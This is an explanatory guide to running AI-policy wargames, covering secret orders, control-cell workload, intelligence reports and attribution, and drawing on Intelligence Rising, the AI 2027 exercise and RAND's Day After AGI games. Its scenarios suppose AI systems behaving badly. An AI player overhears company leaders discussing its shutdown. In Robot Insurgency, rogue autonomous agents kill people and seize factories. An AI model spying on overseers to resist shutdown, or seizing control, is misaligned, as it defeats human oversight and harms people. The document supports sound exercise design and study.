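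The lab can make its secret project less conspicuous by assigning some researchers to public work, but this lowers the secret project's chance of success. Suppose each researcher provides one die, as in the 2020 version, a 5 or 6 is a success, and one success is enough to complete a project. The chance of completing it with *n* researchers is then 1 − (2/3)^*n*, which is 91 per cent if all six work on the successor model and 80 per cent if four do. Putting the other two on a consumer product lowers the chance by 11 percentage points, but it gives the lab a chance of a product and something to announce. If all six worked in secret, everyone would notice that a leading AI lab had apparently done no research.

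The public-action rule strengthens this kind of inference by making each team's secrets easier to count. It also limits how much a team can hide at once, so a team with two policies to hide has to choose between them or wait a turn. Without the rule, all four teams could hide all their policies and research in the same turn, leaving the facilitator with no player moves to announce and the teams with nothing to respond to.

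Teams can still mislead each other under this rule, because they choose which action to show. In the example, the lab shows its safety framework and hides the computing power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw players in most games use underhand tactics in private while appearing respectable in public. A cautious team will also take one secret action every turn, even a trivial one, so that the others can't tell which turns matter. The rival lab in the example didn't do this, which revealed to everyone that it had no secret policy that month.

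Build-ups may be less destabilising when rivals can see them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that when states increased their military power, this could be less destabilising than when they increased their cyber power. They suggested this could be because military power inevitably grows in public, whereas players could often build cyber power through private actions. They also noted that using cyber power seemed to break fewer norms, which might make players readier to use it. These are the facilitators' impressions, not the result of comparing games with and without the public-action rule, but they suggest that a designer who forces more actions into the open may get a calmer game.

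Players can notice a rival's unexplained spending only if the game tracks what teams spend. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer who played D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame*, a three-round game with about 40 players, complains that it doesn't model resources at all. A company can declare that it is releasing a new model, or a government that it is launching cyberattacks, subject only to the game master's approval. A secret project therefore takes nothing away from a team's other plans, so rivals can't detect it by noticing cutbacks elsewhere. The designer would limit actions by five resources, including computing power, talent and capital. For secrecy to work well, players would also need to know roughly how much of these resources other teams have.

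### The AI Futures Project's single table

The AI Futures Project gives people individual roles and may seat all of them around one table. Its exercise comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. In a Montréal session, which organisers advertised as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the scenario starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Participants play the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of the scenario, and the session takes three to four hours.

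In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in this kind of exercise, after a dice roll decided the AI's values. A dozen people sat around a conference table, with the players of the US president and chief of staff directly across from Adler, and one man played the entire AI safety ecosystem. Each turn covered a few months, so the group could play out a crisis in much more detail than *Intelligence Rising* allows with its two-year rounds. Neither Adler nor the Montréal organisers mention written orders, a limit on actions or a requirement to make some actions public.

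They don't give a rule on private conversation either, and other accounts leave this unclear. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran the exercise once unchanged and later adapted it for animal advocates. Its *AGI animals wargame* reports that 19 players stayed in character and negotiated with one another over four rounds and three hours in September 2025. Someone attempted an undercover investigation in China, so players could evidently try covert actions, but the report doesn't explain who at the event heard about it. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, one reader wanted to learn the AI Futures exercise's rules, and another, who had played it for more than six hours, felt that the game master had to make quick ad hoc decisions.

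It is unknown whether players in the original exercise may leave the table, pass notes or give "Reality" secret orders. Most conversation is probably public because everyone sits at one table, but players could whisper or step outside during a 30-minute turn, so Adler's description isn't enough to call it an open game.

The choice matters especially for the person who plays the AI. If the company's leaders discuss a shutdown in their seats, the AI player hears them. This may be realistic for a company whose AI agents read its messages and take notes in its meetings, but the leaders should know they are taking that risk. A group that copies the format can settle this before the first turn, for example by letting players leave the room to talk but allowing the AI player to listen to any conversation near a laptop or phone.

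## What does a control cell do, and how much work is it?

Secret orders and separate rooms create work that an open game doesn't require. Controllers have to read each order, decide its effects and tell each team only what that team would find out. The Australian Army's *Wargaming Handbook* (2022), which draws on the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook, warns that keeping a game closed puts a significant burden on controllers. If they fall behind, players get late or contradictory briefings and can't tell the controllers' mistakes from the fog of war.

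### The jobs

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) lists ways that professional military wargames fail. Its writers, who worked at the US Naval War College and at CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, drew largely on their own experience, so the list shows what can go wrong but not how often. They say controllers translate players' decisions into terms the game can handle, enforce the rules, work out the results and report them to players with realistic gaps in the information.

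All of this depends on the ground truth, so one controller should be responsible for recording it and keeping the visibility table up to date.

The Australian handbook lists four ways to resolve an action. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data decide the outcome. In semi-rigid adjudication, an umpire can overrule them, and in free adjudication the umpire relies on professional judgement. In consensual adjudication, players and umpires agree on what happened. Consensual adjudication only works for public actions, because players can't discuss an order they aren't supposed to know about. In an open game, someone playing the government might object that no lab can build a data centre in a month. If the order is secret, the umpire has more work to do, because they have to notice the problem without the players' help.

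The US Army War College mostly uses free adjudication because its games deal with strategy, as Markley explains in the *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (2015). Its umpires must know the subject and be able to explain their rulings. In a closed game, an explanation may reveal another team's secret, so the umpire has to write the explanation down and save it for the debrief.

Controllers then brief each team, which includes deciding what its spies and analysts have found. They also play everyone who has no team, such as courts, the press, chip makers and other countries. McHugh worried that controllers who play the opposition don't try to win. Weuve and colleagues describe controllers who forget that they work for the control cell and play to win when they shouldn't. Playing to win is especially unfair in a closed game, where a controller playing the rival lab may have read everyone's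 secret orders. Controllers can guard against this by writing the rival lab's orders before they open the players' orders.

Someone also has to carry messages between rooms, watch for leaks and record in the visibility table any that can't be undone.

At the War College, umpires judge how the teams' actions affect each other, while facilitators manage the time and keep the discussion on topic. A lone facilitator has to do both, and can't easily supervise a room while processing many secret orders. The college also puts much more into preparation than most small AI exercises could. According to Markley, the team running a game starts planning about 100 days ahead and ideally begins rehearsing three to five working days ahead. At the rehearsal, the umpires explain how they will rule, and the team checks that planned events come at the right time. During the game, the team often meets in the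 breaks to adjust the schedule.

### When two secret actions collide

Secret actions are hardest to resolve when they affect each other, because neither team can point out the conflict. Suppose that on turn 2 of the earlier example, the lab secretly moves its model's weights to a more secure data centre and deletes the old copy. On the same turn, the rival government tries to hack into the old data centre and copy the weights. If the weights are still there, the hack succeeds on at least one 5 or 6 from three dice, a 70 per cent chance.

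A facilitator who simply works down a pile of orders lets the pile decide the result. If the theft is on top, the hackers get their 70 per cent chance. If the move is on top, the weights have gone and the hackers have no chance. It is fairer to work out which event comes first in the world of the game:

1. Read every order before ruling on any of them. The facilitator can then see that two orders concern the same files.
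2. Establish the timing. The facilitator needs to know when the lab will finish the move, but asking would suggest to the lab that the date matters. The order form should therefore ask every team when and where each action takes place. Here, the lab has written "middle of the month" and the rival government "as soon as possible".
3. Set the odds before rolling. The facilitator decides that the hackers get in before the move on a 1, 2 or 3, and after it on a 4, 5 or 6.
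4. Resolve the events in the order in which they happen. If the hackers get in first, they roll to copy the weights, and the lab then moves a model that the rival government may already have. If the move comes first, the hackers find nothing and don't roll.
5. Roll separately for whether the lab notices the hackers. It does on a 1 or 2.
6. Record the results, and only then write the briefings.

If the move itself always succeeds, the theft now has a 35 per cent chance. These are four of the possible results:

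| What happened | The lab's briefing | The rival government's briefing |
|---|---|---|
| The hackers copied the weights before the move, and the lab didn't notice | The model is running at the new data centre. You have deleted the old copy. | You have a complete copy of the weights. |
| The hackers got in before the move but failed to copy the weights, and the lab didn't notice | The model is running at the new data centre. You have deleted the old copy. | Your hackers got into the network but could not copy the weights. |
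| The hackers got in after the move, and the lab didn't notice | The model is running at the new data centre. You have deleted the old copy. | Your hackers got into the network but did not find the weights. |
| The hackers got in after the move, and the lab noticed | The model is running at the new data centre. You have deleted the old copy. Your security staff have found signs of an intruder at the old data centre, but don't know who it was or when they first got in. | Your hackers got into the network but did not find the weights. |

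The lab gets the same briefing in the first three cases, so it feels equally safe whether or not the rival government has its model. In the last two cases, the rival government can't tell whether its spies picked the wrong building or the lab moved the weights. It also doesn't find out that the lab noticed the break-in. A facilitator trying to be helpful might explain that the lab had already moved the weights, but this would reveal a secret order that the hackers had no way of seeing.

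The order in which facilitators resolve moves has mattered in real games. In one online game of *Intelligence Rising*, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters when Alphabet was one step away from artificial general intelligence. The facilitator applied the attack first, which left Alphabet with a single unit of research talent, and Alphabet's attempt at the last step failed. Alphabet would have had far better odds if the facilitator had resolved the research first. Both moves were public, so the players could follow the ruling. When secret orders conflict, the losing team may never learn that the facilitator made a ruling, and so may have no chance to dispute it.

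Facilitators also differ in how they rule. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that, as facilitators, they varied in how they resolved actions such as nationalising a company and how they judged whether an advanced AI was safe. They shared lessons with one another, but the variation makes their games harder to compare. A control cell that expects thefts, raids and sabotage can reduce this variation by agreeing before the exercise on the order in which to resolve them.

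### How many people does it take?

In a game with *n* parties, each can talk privately to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 private channels. Twelve players, roughly the size of Adler's group, have 6 channels if they form four teams of three and 66 if each plays a separate role.

If the control cell passes on one message for each of the 66 channels and each message takes a minute, the messages alone take 66 minutes a turn. Players won't use every channel every turn, though, and nobody has to carry their messages if they talk to each other directly. Even then, the facilitator may need to know what they agreed, which is a known problem in online games of *Intelligence Rising*.

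Rulings and briefings take time too. Suppose four teams each take two actions in a 30-minute turn, the facilitator needs three minutes to resolve each action, and each team then gets a three-minute private briefing. The eight actions take 24 minutes and the four briefings take 12, so one facilitator needs 36 minutes, which is longer than the turn. Two facilitators who share the work evenly need 18 minutes.

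The turn would be longer still, because the facilitators can't start until the orders arrive. If teams take 20 minutes to write their orders, each turn lasts 56 minutes with one facilitator and 38 with two, so six turns take 5.6 or 3.8 hours. Two facilitators also need a few minutes to compare notes, so adding the second doesn't quite halve the time they need.

Three minutes is only an assumption, and a treaty or a cyberattack could easily take ten. Weuve and colleagues advise designers to ask how long a typical interaction takes to process, how many interactions they expect and how many they can process at once. A small control cell can estimate the processing time by inventing one turn's orders and timing how long it takes to work through them.

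Few descriptions of closed games give both the number of players and the number of staff. MIT's fully closed game of 1960 had seven controllers for fourteen players, or one for every two. *Intelligence Rising* is only partly closed and needs far fewer staff. Its 43 games usually had 8 to 12 players. The three lead facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 games, sometimes together, which averages about 1.3 facilitators per game, or one for every six to ten players. At least 32 games had only one of the three. An amateur version, in which each of four groups has secret goals, uses one to three organisers for 8 to 20 players.

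On these figures, fully closed play took three to five times as many staff per player. Two formats aren't enough to establish a rule, and these two differ in more than secrecy. For example, MIT's controllers also played the rest of the world and wrote intelligence reports. But the difference is large enough to make the staffing of *Intelligence Rising* a poor guide to a game in which every message goes through control.

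Clear rules can make the facilitator's job easier. CSER reports that *Intelligence Rising* required less expertise to run after its designers codified the actors' powers and resources, the research options and how to resolve actions. Free-form actions still demanded a lot of on-the-spot judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that one person can often manage a tabletop exercise alone. Full-scale wargames, by contrast, can take a year or more to plan and often need many umpires, facilitators and note-takers.

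*The Endgame*, Phoenix's game for about 40 players, lasted roughly an hour and a half and had light rules that players could learn very quickly. The player who found the game master's decisions in the AI Futures exercise too hasty had the same complaint about *The Endgame*. Yet they thought they had learned about as much from it as from the AI Futures exercise, which took at least four times as long. This is one player's impression, but it suggests that rushed rulings may harm a game's realism more than its value to players. It is unclear whether *The Endgame* had secret orders, so its game master may have been short of time even without them.

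### Idle players

While the control cell works through secret orders, players have to wait. Weuve and colleagues warn that bored players stir up trouble or drop out of their roles, and tend to draw others in with them. Something similar happened in *The Endgame*, where the three players representing the public did little but grumble for two rounds and then attempted a coup against the US government. Nobody resolved whether the coup had succeeded. The game had originally included an EU team as well, but its players reportedly found little to do. In online games of *Intelligence Rising*, players were more easily distracted by their email.

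Having fewer secrets is the most effective remedy. If each team in the workload example takes one action instead of two, a lone facilitator needs 24 minutes instead of 36. The facilitator can also resolve public actions in front of everyone, so that players have something to watch and discuss. Teams can negotiate while the control cell deals with the rest. Replacing private meetings with short written briefings for every team also saves time.

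Fixed deadlines help with slow teams, because an order that arrives late can wait until the next turn. The control cell needs a deadline too, and if it can't settle a complicated action in time, it can tell the team that the operation is still under way. But deadlines can leave a team too little time to react. In the online game in which China attacked Alphabet, the US team had used both of its actions and had about two minutes left when Alphabet openly began research towards artificial general intelligence. One US player spent those minutes frantic and only later thought of sending in the army. The player was left with a vivid sense of how a disaster could depend on such a moment, so the deadline arguably taught them something. If nobody had told the players about the deadline beforehand, it would merely have been unfair.

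Players can also lose interest because they can't see what their decisions achieve. Weuve and colleagues found that players become frustrated when outcomes seem arbitrary or they don't know whether an action had any effect. A closed game creates this uncertainty on purpose. The control cell can at least tell a team what its own staff would notice, and explain the dice rules to everyone. Players who know the range of possible results are more likely to blame an unlikely one on bad luck than on the organisers plotting against them.

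### Contradictory briefings

Contradictions arise when two controllers rule separately, or when one controller forgets on turn 5 what they decided on turn 2. Suppose one controller tells the rival government that it has copied the lab's weights, while another tells the lab that an inspection has ruled out copying. Someone would object at once in an open game, but no player in a closed game sees both briefings, so the mistake can go unnoticed until the debrief.

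A written log prevents most of these mistakes. Each entry should list the turn, the order, the odds, the roll, the result and the teams that know about it. Before sending a briefing, the controller checks it against the log. The log also helps after the exercise, because Weuve and colleagues point out that undocumented "hand waving" by controllers can distort everyone's understanding of what happened. If the control cell finds a contradiction during play, it can correct it with a message such as "Your security staff have withdrawn their earlier report". It should also mark the entry as an organisers' error, so that nobody blames the players for believing the original report.

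The log should also contain the text of any agreements. In the same online game, the US player drafted a treaty clause in which China promised not to hack anyone and gave up some of its cyber power. China's player copied the treaty into a new draft without that clause, and the US player, under time pressure, signed it and didn't notice the change. If the facilitator had kept the official text and read out the changes, the players would at least have known what they were signing.

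Some contradictions start before play, when the organisers haven't made the ground truth clear. In a test of *The Endgame*, players were confused about whether the AI team represented a superintelligence acting on its own or humans misusing a powerful model, which call for different responses. Organisers who want to hide the answer from the other teams still have to write it down and give it to the AI team.

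### Accidental disclosure

A facilitator can reveal a secret by sending a briefing to the wrong team, leaving the visibility table on a shared screen or answering a question too fully. A second facilitator can check each briefing before it goes out, asking which team it is for and whether that team could know every fact in it. In an online game, facilitators can set up a private channel for each team in advance and test it with a harmless message.

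Players also reveal their own secrets when they don't understand the procedure. Alphabet's player wanted to do the dangerous research in secret but didn't fully understand how secret actions worked, and assigned the researchers openly. By then it was too late to hide them. China then attacked, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. The facilitator later thought that Alphabet could plausibly have kept such a project secret and that dice should have decided it, but the move had come as a surprise. An order form with boxes marked "public" and "secret" would have made the player choose, and a practice turn would have shown what the choice meant.

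Timing can give secrets away even when every briefing is correct. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computerised training game in which ships could hide by keeping their radars off. He noticed that the computer switched from two-minute to 30-second turns when missiles were incoming. He kept his radars off until he saw the switch, then turned them on and shot at the missiles. A facilitator who calls an extra break whenever someone steals a model gives players the same kind of warning. Breaks and briefings should therefore come at fixed times, including on turns when nothing secret has happened.

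## How does control decide what intelligence a team receives?

A team's briefing covers the results of its own plans, and often what its spies and analysts believe about everyone else. The control cell knows the true situation, so it has to decide what each intelligence report leaves out or gets wrong, and how late it arrives. Control can write the reports before play, or generate them during play from the ground truth, using set rates of error and delay.

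### Reports written before play

A designer who writes reports in advance fixes their wording and the turn on which each arrives. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of two House committees. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the scenario began in summer 2027 with a Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. Meanwhile, US intelligence detected preparations for a cyberattack, so the lawmakers had a suspect before any attack took place.

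Prepared reports suit organisers who want to compare groups, because every group reads the same words. Experts can check them beforehand, and control doesn't have to invent anything while players wait. But prepared reports can't take account of what players do. If the government persuades a lab on turn 2 to pause its research, a turn 3 report that the research is speeding up will make no sense.

One remedy is to write several versions of a report. Setear describes board games for one player, such as *Ambush*, in which moving into a new space sends the player to a paragraph in a booklet. There the player may find that nothing happens, that the enemy opens fire or, occasionally, that the fire is coming from an enemy they can't locate. A control cell could likewise prepare one report for a lab that pauses and another for a lab that carries on. The number of versions grows quickly, though. If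 players make one yes-or-no decision a turn and every combination matters, turn 2 needs two versions of a report and turn 6 needs 32.

### Reports generated from the ground truth

To generate a report, the control cell starts from what is true and adds errors by chance. Suppose a government has an informant in a rival's AI programme. When the rival has made a breakthrough, the informant reports one 70 per cent of the time, which is the informant's hit rate. When there is no breakthrough, the informant still reports one 20 per cent of the time, which is the false alarm rate. Information takes one turn to arrive. On turn 4, the control cell works as follows:

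1. Look up whether the rival had a breakthrough on turn 3.
2. Roll a ten-sided die where the players can't see it. If there was a breakthrough, the informant reports it on a 1 to 7. If there wasn't, the informant reports one anyway on a 1 or 2.
3. Write the report, and tell the players that the information dates from turn 3.
4. Log the truth, the roll and the report for the debrief.

Delay also causes errors. If the rival makes its breakthrough on turn 4, that turn's report still describes the situation on turn 3. It has only a 20 per cent chance of mentioning a breakthrough, and if it does, it is right by accident.

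Generated reports stay consistent with what the players have done, and organisers can use the log in the debrief to separate bad luck from bad judgement. But luck also makes groups harder to compare, since two governments facing the same rival can get opposite reports. Organisers can avoid this by making the rolls once before the first session and reusing them. They can also write a positive and a negative version of each report in advance and roll to choose between them, which leaves less to write during play.

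### How far should a report change a player's mind?

Suppose the government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival has a breakthrough, and the informant then reports one. Of 100 governments in this position, 30 face a rival with a breakthrough, and 21 of them get a report of it. Of the other 70, 14 get a report anyway. The report is therefore true for 21 of the 35 governments that receive one, or 60 per cent.

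Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of numbers. If *B* is a breakthrough and *R* is a report of one, then:

P(*B* given *R*) = P(*R* given *B*) × P(*B*) ÷ [P(*R* given *B*) × P(*B*) + P(*R* given no *B*) × P(no *B*)]

Here that is 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.21 ÷ 0.35, which is 0.6.

If a second informant with the same rates also reports a breakthrough, the government starts from 60 per cent and the rule gives 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 84 per cent. This holds only if the two informants are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. If the first informant repeats the story, the government should stay at 60 per cent, because the informant would have repeated it whether or not it was true.

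Players can mistake a repeated report for a second source. The same informant may talk to two agencies, or a newspaper may print a leak of the original report. The control cell should therefore log where each report came from and decide in advance whether players can find this out. If they ask and the control cell hasn't decided, it can't tell them whether they should be 60 or 84 per cent confident.

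Sources can also disagree. Suppose the second informant reports that there is no breakthrough. Informants give that report 30 per cent of the time when there is a breakthrough and 80 per cent of the time when there isn't, so the government should lower its estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 60 to 36 per cent, and the two reports almost cancel out. A designer who wants players to argue can give the conflicting reports to different people, such as the head of intelligence and the defence secretary, and see whether they compare them.

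An informant's silence is also evidence, as long as the players know that the informant was looking. Suppose the government gets reports of a breakthrough in two of six turns and hears nothing in the other four. If the rival's position hasn't changed and each turn's report is independent, the chance of a breakthrough is about 9 per cent, well below the government's starting estimate. Players who count only the two alarming reports will put it at 84 per cent. A control cell encourages this mistake if it sends reports only when the news is alarming. It can avoid this by sending "No sign of a breakthrough this month" on the other turns.

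### How error rates shape the crisis

The control cell chooses the error rates, and so has a large say in whether a crisis happens at all. Suppose the government will mobilise its forces once it is at least 75 per cent sure of a breakthrough. Its starting estimate is still 30 per cent and the hit rate is still 70 per cent. Only the false alarm rate varies:

| False alarm rate | Belief after one positive report | Belief after two independent positive reports | Positive reports needed to reach 75% | Chance of at least one false alarm in six turns |
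|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 99% | 1 | 26% |
| 20% | 60% | 84% | 2 | 74% |
| 50% | 38% | 46% | 6 | 98% |

A single report from the most reliable informant is enough for mobilisation, so a rare false alarm can start a war. If the informant is the least reliable one, a government that weighs the evidence properly would need a positive report on every turn of a six-turn game, even though the rival has behaved no differently. If players mobilise on turn 2, organisers should check the error rates they set for the informant before concluding that governments are too quick to mobilise.

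False alarms can make people freeze instead of attack. Setear gives the example of General George McClellan in the American Civil War. McClellan was a brilliant organiser, but he froze in the field because he kept seeing large Confederate forces that weren't there.

To weigh a report properly, players need some idea of how often the source detects real events and how often it raises false alarms. A short track record gives them both: "This informant caught seven of the last ten breakthroughs, and raised the alarm in two of ten months when nothing had happened." Calling the informant "70 per cent reliable" leaves out the false alarms. Organisers who would rather keep players uncertain can withhold the record, but in the debrief they should then judge players on what the players could have known.

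### Confidence wording and deliberate falsehood

Most intelligence reports use words such as "probably" instead of numbers, and players will read these words differently. The control cell can hand out a card that defines them, for example by setting "probably" at 55 to 80 per cent. The cell should also state what an estimate is based on, since analysts who put the chance of a breakthrough at 50 per cent may have years of evidence pointing both ways or may be guessing without any.

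Players also need to know whether they are reading a source's claim or the analysts' conclusion. If the analysts thought a breakthrough was 30 per cent likely and raised their estimate to 60 per cent after reading the informant's report, the new estimate already accounts for that report. A player who treats the estimate as fresh evidence and revises upwards again counts the report twice.

The errors so far have all been honest, but some old board games about nineteenth-century wars also included deliberate deception. Setear describes how players moved their units face down, along with a few dummies, and an opponent usually had to attack or send cavalry to find out which were real. In an AI exercise, an informant may invent a breakthrough for money, or the rival may feed the informant a false story. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival controls the informant and always has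 them report a breakthrough. One positive report then raises the government's belief from 30 per cent to 53 per cent, rather than 60.

The control cell should give every false report a cause within the game, such as a careless analyst or a bribed informant, and record that cause in the log. Otherwise the organisers can't explain in the debrief why the report was false, and players can't learn how they might have noticed. Only characters should lie. If an organiser, speaking out of character, says a turn will last 20 minutes and ends it after ten, players will stop trusting the rules and spend their time second-guessing the organisers.

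### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's Day After AGI series relies on prepared intelligence. According to Girven, its team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by autumn 2025, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to about 13 people in each two-hour session. The number of simulations is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which ten to sixteen players face a scenario in two turns. Players need no preparation, and the format is simple enough to repeat often. Some groups draw on their own professional experience, while others play members of the National Security Council, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. On each turn, a subject expert briefs the players on intelligence and public information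 and answers their questions, then leaves them to discuss what to recommend to the president. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything it doesn't mention is the same as today. At the end, the facilitator asks players to look back at their first decisions given what they have since learned.

The exercise needs no opposing team because the fog comes entirely from what the organisers have left out of the briefing. A facilitator, an expert and a note-taker can therefore run a session that would otherwise need separate rooms and secret orders. The drawback is that everyone in the room has the same gaps in their information, so no player holds a report that contradicts a colleague's. There is also no foreign team to take offence at a false accusation.

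### Two claims that players could not check

In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, players had to judge an intelligence report about China and a claim by an American company. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the opening report, in which US intelligence had learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. On turn 2, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support, having passed a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI.

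In Girven's shorter account, China announces the programme. This difference matters to a designer because a government might announce a huge budget to frighten its rivals, whereas a secret decision is less likely to be a bluff, unless someone meant spies to find it.

A perfect spy could have found out whether Beijing had approved the money, but not whether $200 billion can buy AGI in a year, because that is a technical question Beijing might get wrong too. Players recognized this and discussed how to judge the technical claims behind both the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement. Their recommendations also depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed it would give whoever got there first a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that cut short the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's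 lead for an understanding with China.

Something like turn 2 has since happened. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Test results don't settle whether they were right. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI agents in unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

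"The company has reached AGI" is too vague for a visibility table. The control cell should record specific results, such as "completes 80 per cent of five-day research tasks", and note which ones the company would show a visiting official. Players can then ask for the right test, and the control cell can tell them in the debrief whether they did.

### Who launched the attack?

Robot Insurgency is about attribution, or working out who or what caused an event. RAND ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The mix varied widely, from one official among twelve players in the third session to all officials in the fourth.

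On turn 1, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and an intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. Players get no information about who is responsible. On turn 2, a week later, they receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread worldwide and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

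Players in every session discussed who was to blame, and Smith and colleagues found that the responses they preferred for different culprits were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that preferably included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks, which a president can't easily ask for while mobilising against China.

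Players found some steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They also asked for a way to attribute AI attacks quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. This request is weak evidence about what governments need, because players will want to know the culprit's identity when an exercise withholds it. Shenk and colleagues report that players' top priority in the Viral Uplift scenario, about an AI-generated virus, was biological surveillance and early warning, which is similarly weak evidence. The clash between responses is more informative, since players might have responded in much the same way whoever was guilty.

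To turn attribution into something players can get right or wrong, a designer has to plan the clues. The designer first chooses the culprit, then lists the suspects and estimates how likely each clue would be if each suspect were guilty. Suppose players begin by giving China a 50 per cent chance, a rogue AI 30 and terrorists 20, and then learn that the attack has also damaged Chinese networks. The designer has put the chance of such damage at 20 per cent if China were guilty, 80 per cent if a rogue AI were and 50 per cent if terrorists were. Multiplying each starting figure by its likelihood gives 10, 24 and 10, which total 44. The rogue AI is now at about 55 per cent and the others at about 23 each, although the report of the damage didn't mention AI.

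A clue that is equally likely whoever is guilty doesn't help a team work out who did it, however dramatic the clue is. The death toll in Los Angeles may be an example. Designers can test their reports this way and will probably find that several only add atmosphere.

The list of options can also reveal the culprit. In Robot Insurgency, the turn 1 synopsis already has the government considering whether to shut down digital systems to contain AI agents. Players at an exercise about AGI will suspect an AI anyway. A designer can counter this by running the same opening with different culprits on different days and telling players that the culprit varies.

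The timing of intelligence matters as much as its content. RAND's players learn the truth for certain after a week of game time, so they never have to decide how much proof is enough. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a harder sequence for exercises about online influence campaigns. Players would start with an ambiguous event, then later receive an apparent confirmation and come under pressure to react. Organisers would count premature attributions and check whether players' confidence matched the evidence. This evaluation has only been proposed, but other exercises could easily use its measures. Each player can write down the percentage chance that each suspect is responsible before and after every report, which takes about a minute.

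Smith and colleagues suggest that RAND might also let players in later runs analyse and attribute the attack quickly, which the first four groups couldn't do. If the later players still couldn't agree on a response, faster attribution would be less valuable than the first four groups assumed.

Attribution isn't central to every RAND scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) covers 26 games about economic crises, business and civil society. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. A designer still has to decide how soon the government sees the unemployment figures in such a game, even though nobody needs to identify a culprit.

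### Whom should players share intelligence with?

Players can pass intelligence on as well as receive it. In RAND's European exercises, criminals exploit a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT. Officials discussed whether to share threat intelligence only with a small circle of trusted allies or widely, even with potential adversaries. Shamir and colleagues list this among the six issues that dominated the three sessions. For domestic warnings, players found it more useful to give specific, practical information to the people most exposed than to issue broad warnings or stay silent.

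The control cell has to decide what happens to a warning after players send it. If each country that receives it has a 5 per cent chance of letting it leak to the criminals, the chance of a leak is 19 per cent when the government tells four allies and 79 per cent when it tells 30 countries. But if it tells only the four, the other 26 can't fix a weakness they haven't heard about, and criminals who know this will attack them first. Without a rule like this for leaks, players have no reason in the game to limit whom they warn.

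An ally may also include the government's own warning in its assessment and send that assessment back a turn later. An unwary player will mistake it for a second source and raise an estimate from 60 to 84 per cent because of a report that the government wrote itself.

Players also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves and had to rely on its developer's voluntary, possibly biased account. If the company would describe its model as safe whether or not it was, that description gives the government no evidence about the model's safety. A test by an outside party could help, though model tests can be misleading in other ways.

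### Questions, and "we do not know"

RAND lets players question the expert who briefs them on both turns. This clears up misunderstandings, but the expert may make up an answer if the script doesn't cover a question. That answer becomes part of the ground truth for that session only, so four groups who ask different questions can end up playing slightly different versions of the scenario. Organisers can reduce the problem by preparing answers to likely questions and logging any new ones for the next session. It also helps if the expert knows only what the team could know, because an expert who has read turn 2 may hint at what happens next by hesitating.

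Letting a team ask unlimited questions hides the fact that collecting intelligence takes limited resources. The commander in Setear's NATO game had a limited supply of reconnaissance flights, signals intelligence and troops to search with. An AI exercise could allow a team three questions a turn and deliver the answers on the next turn. The team would then have to prioritize among questions such as who attacked, whether another attack is coming and which systems are still safe.

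The accurate answer to a team's question is often "we do not know", but that can mean several things. If analysts have looked for a breakthrough and found none, the government in the earlier example should lower its estimate from 30 per cent to 14. If they haven't looked, the estimate should stay at 30. If the control cell has never decided the matter, it should do so before replying. Players can't tell these cases apart unless the reply is more specific, such as "We have searched the networks we can reach and found nothing" or "We have no sources there".

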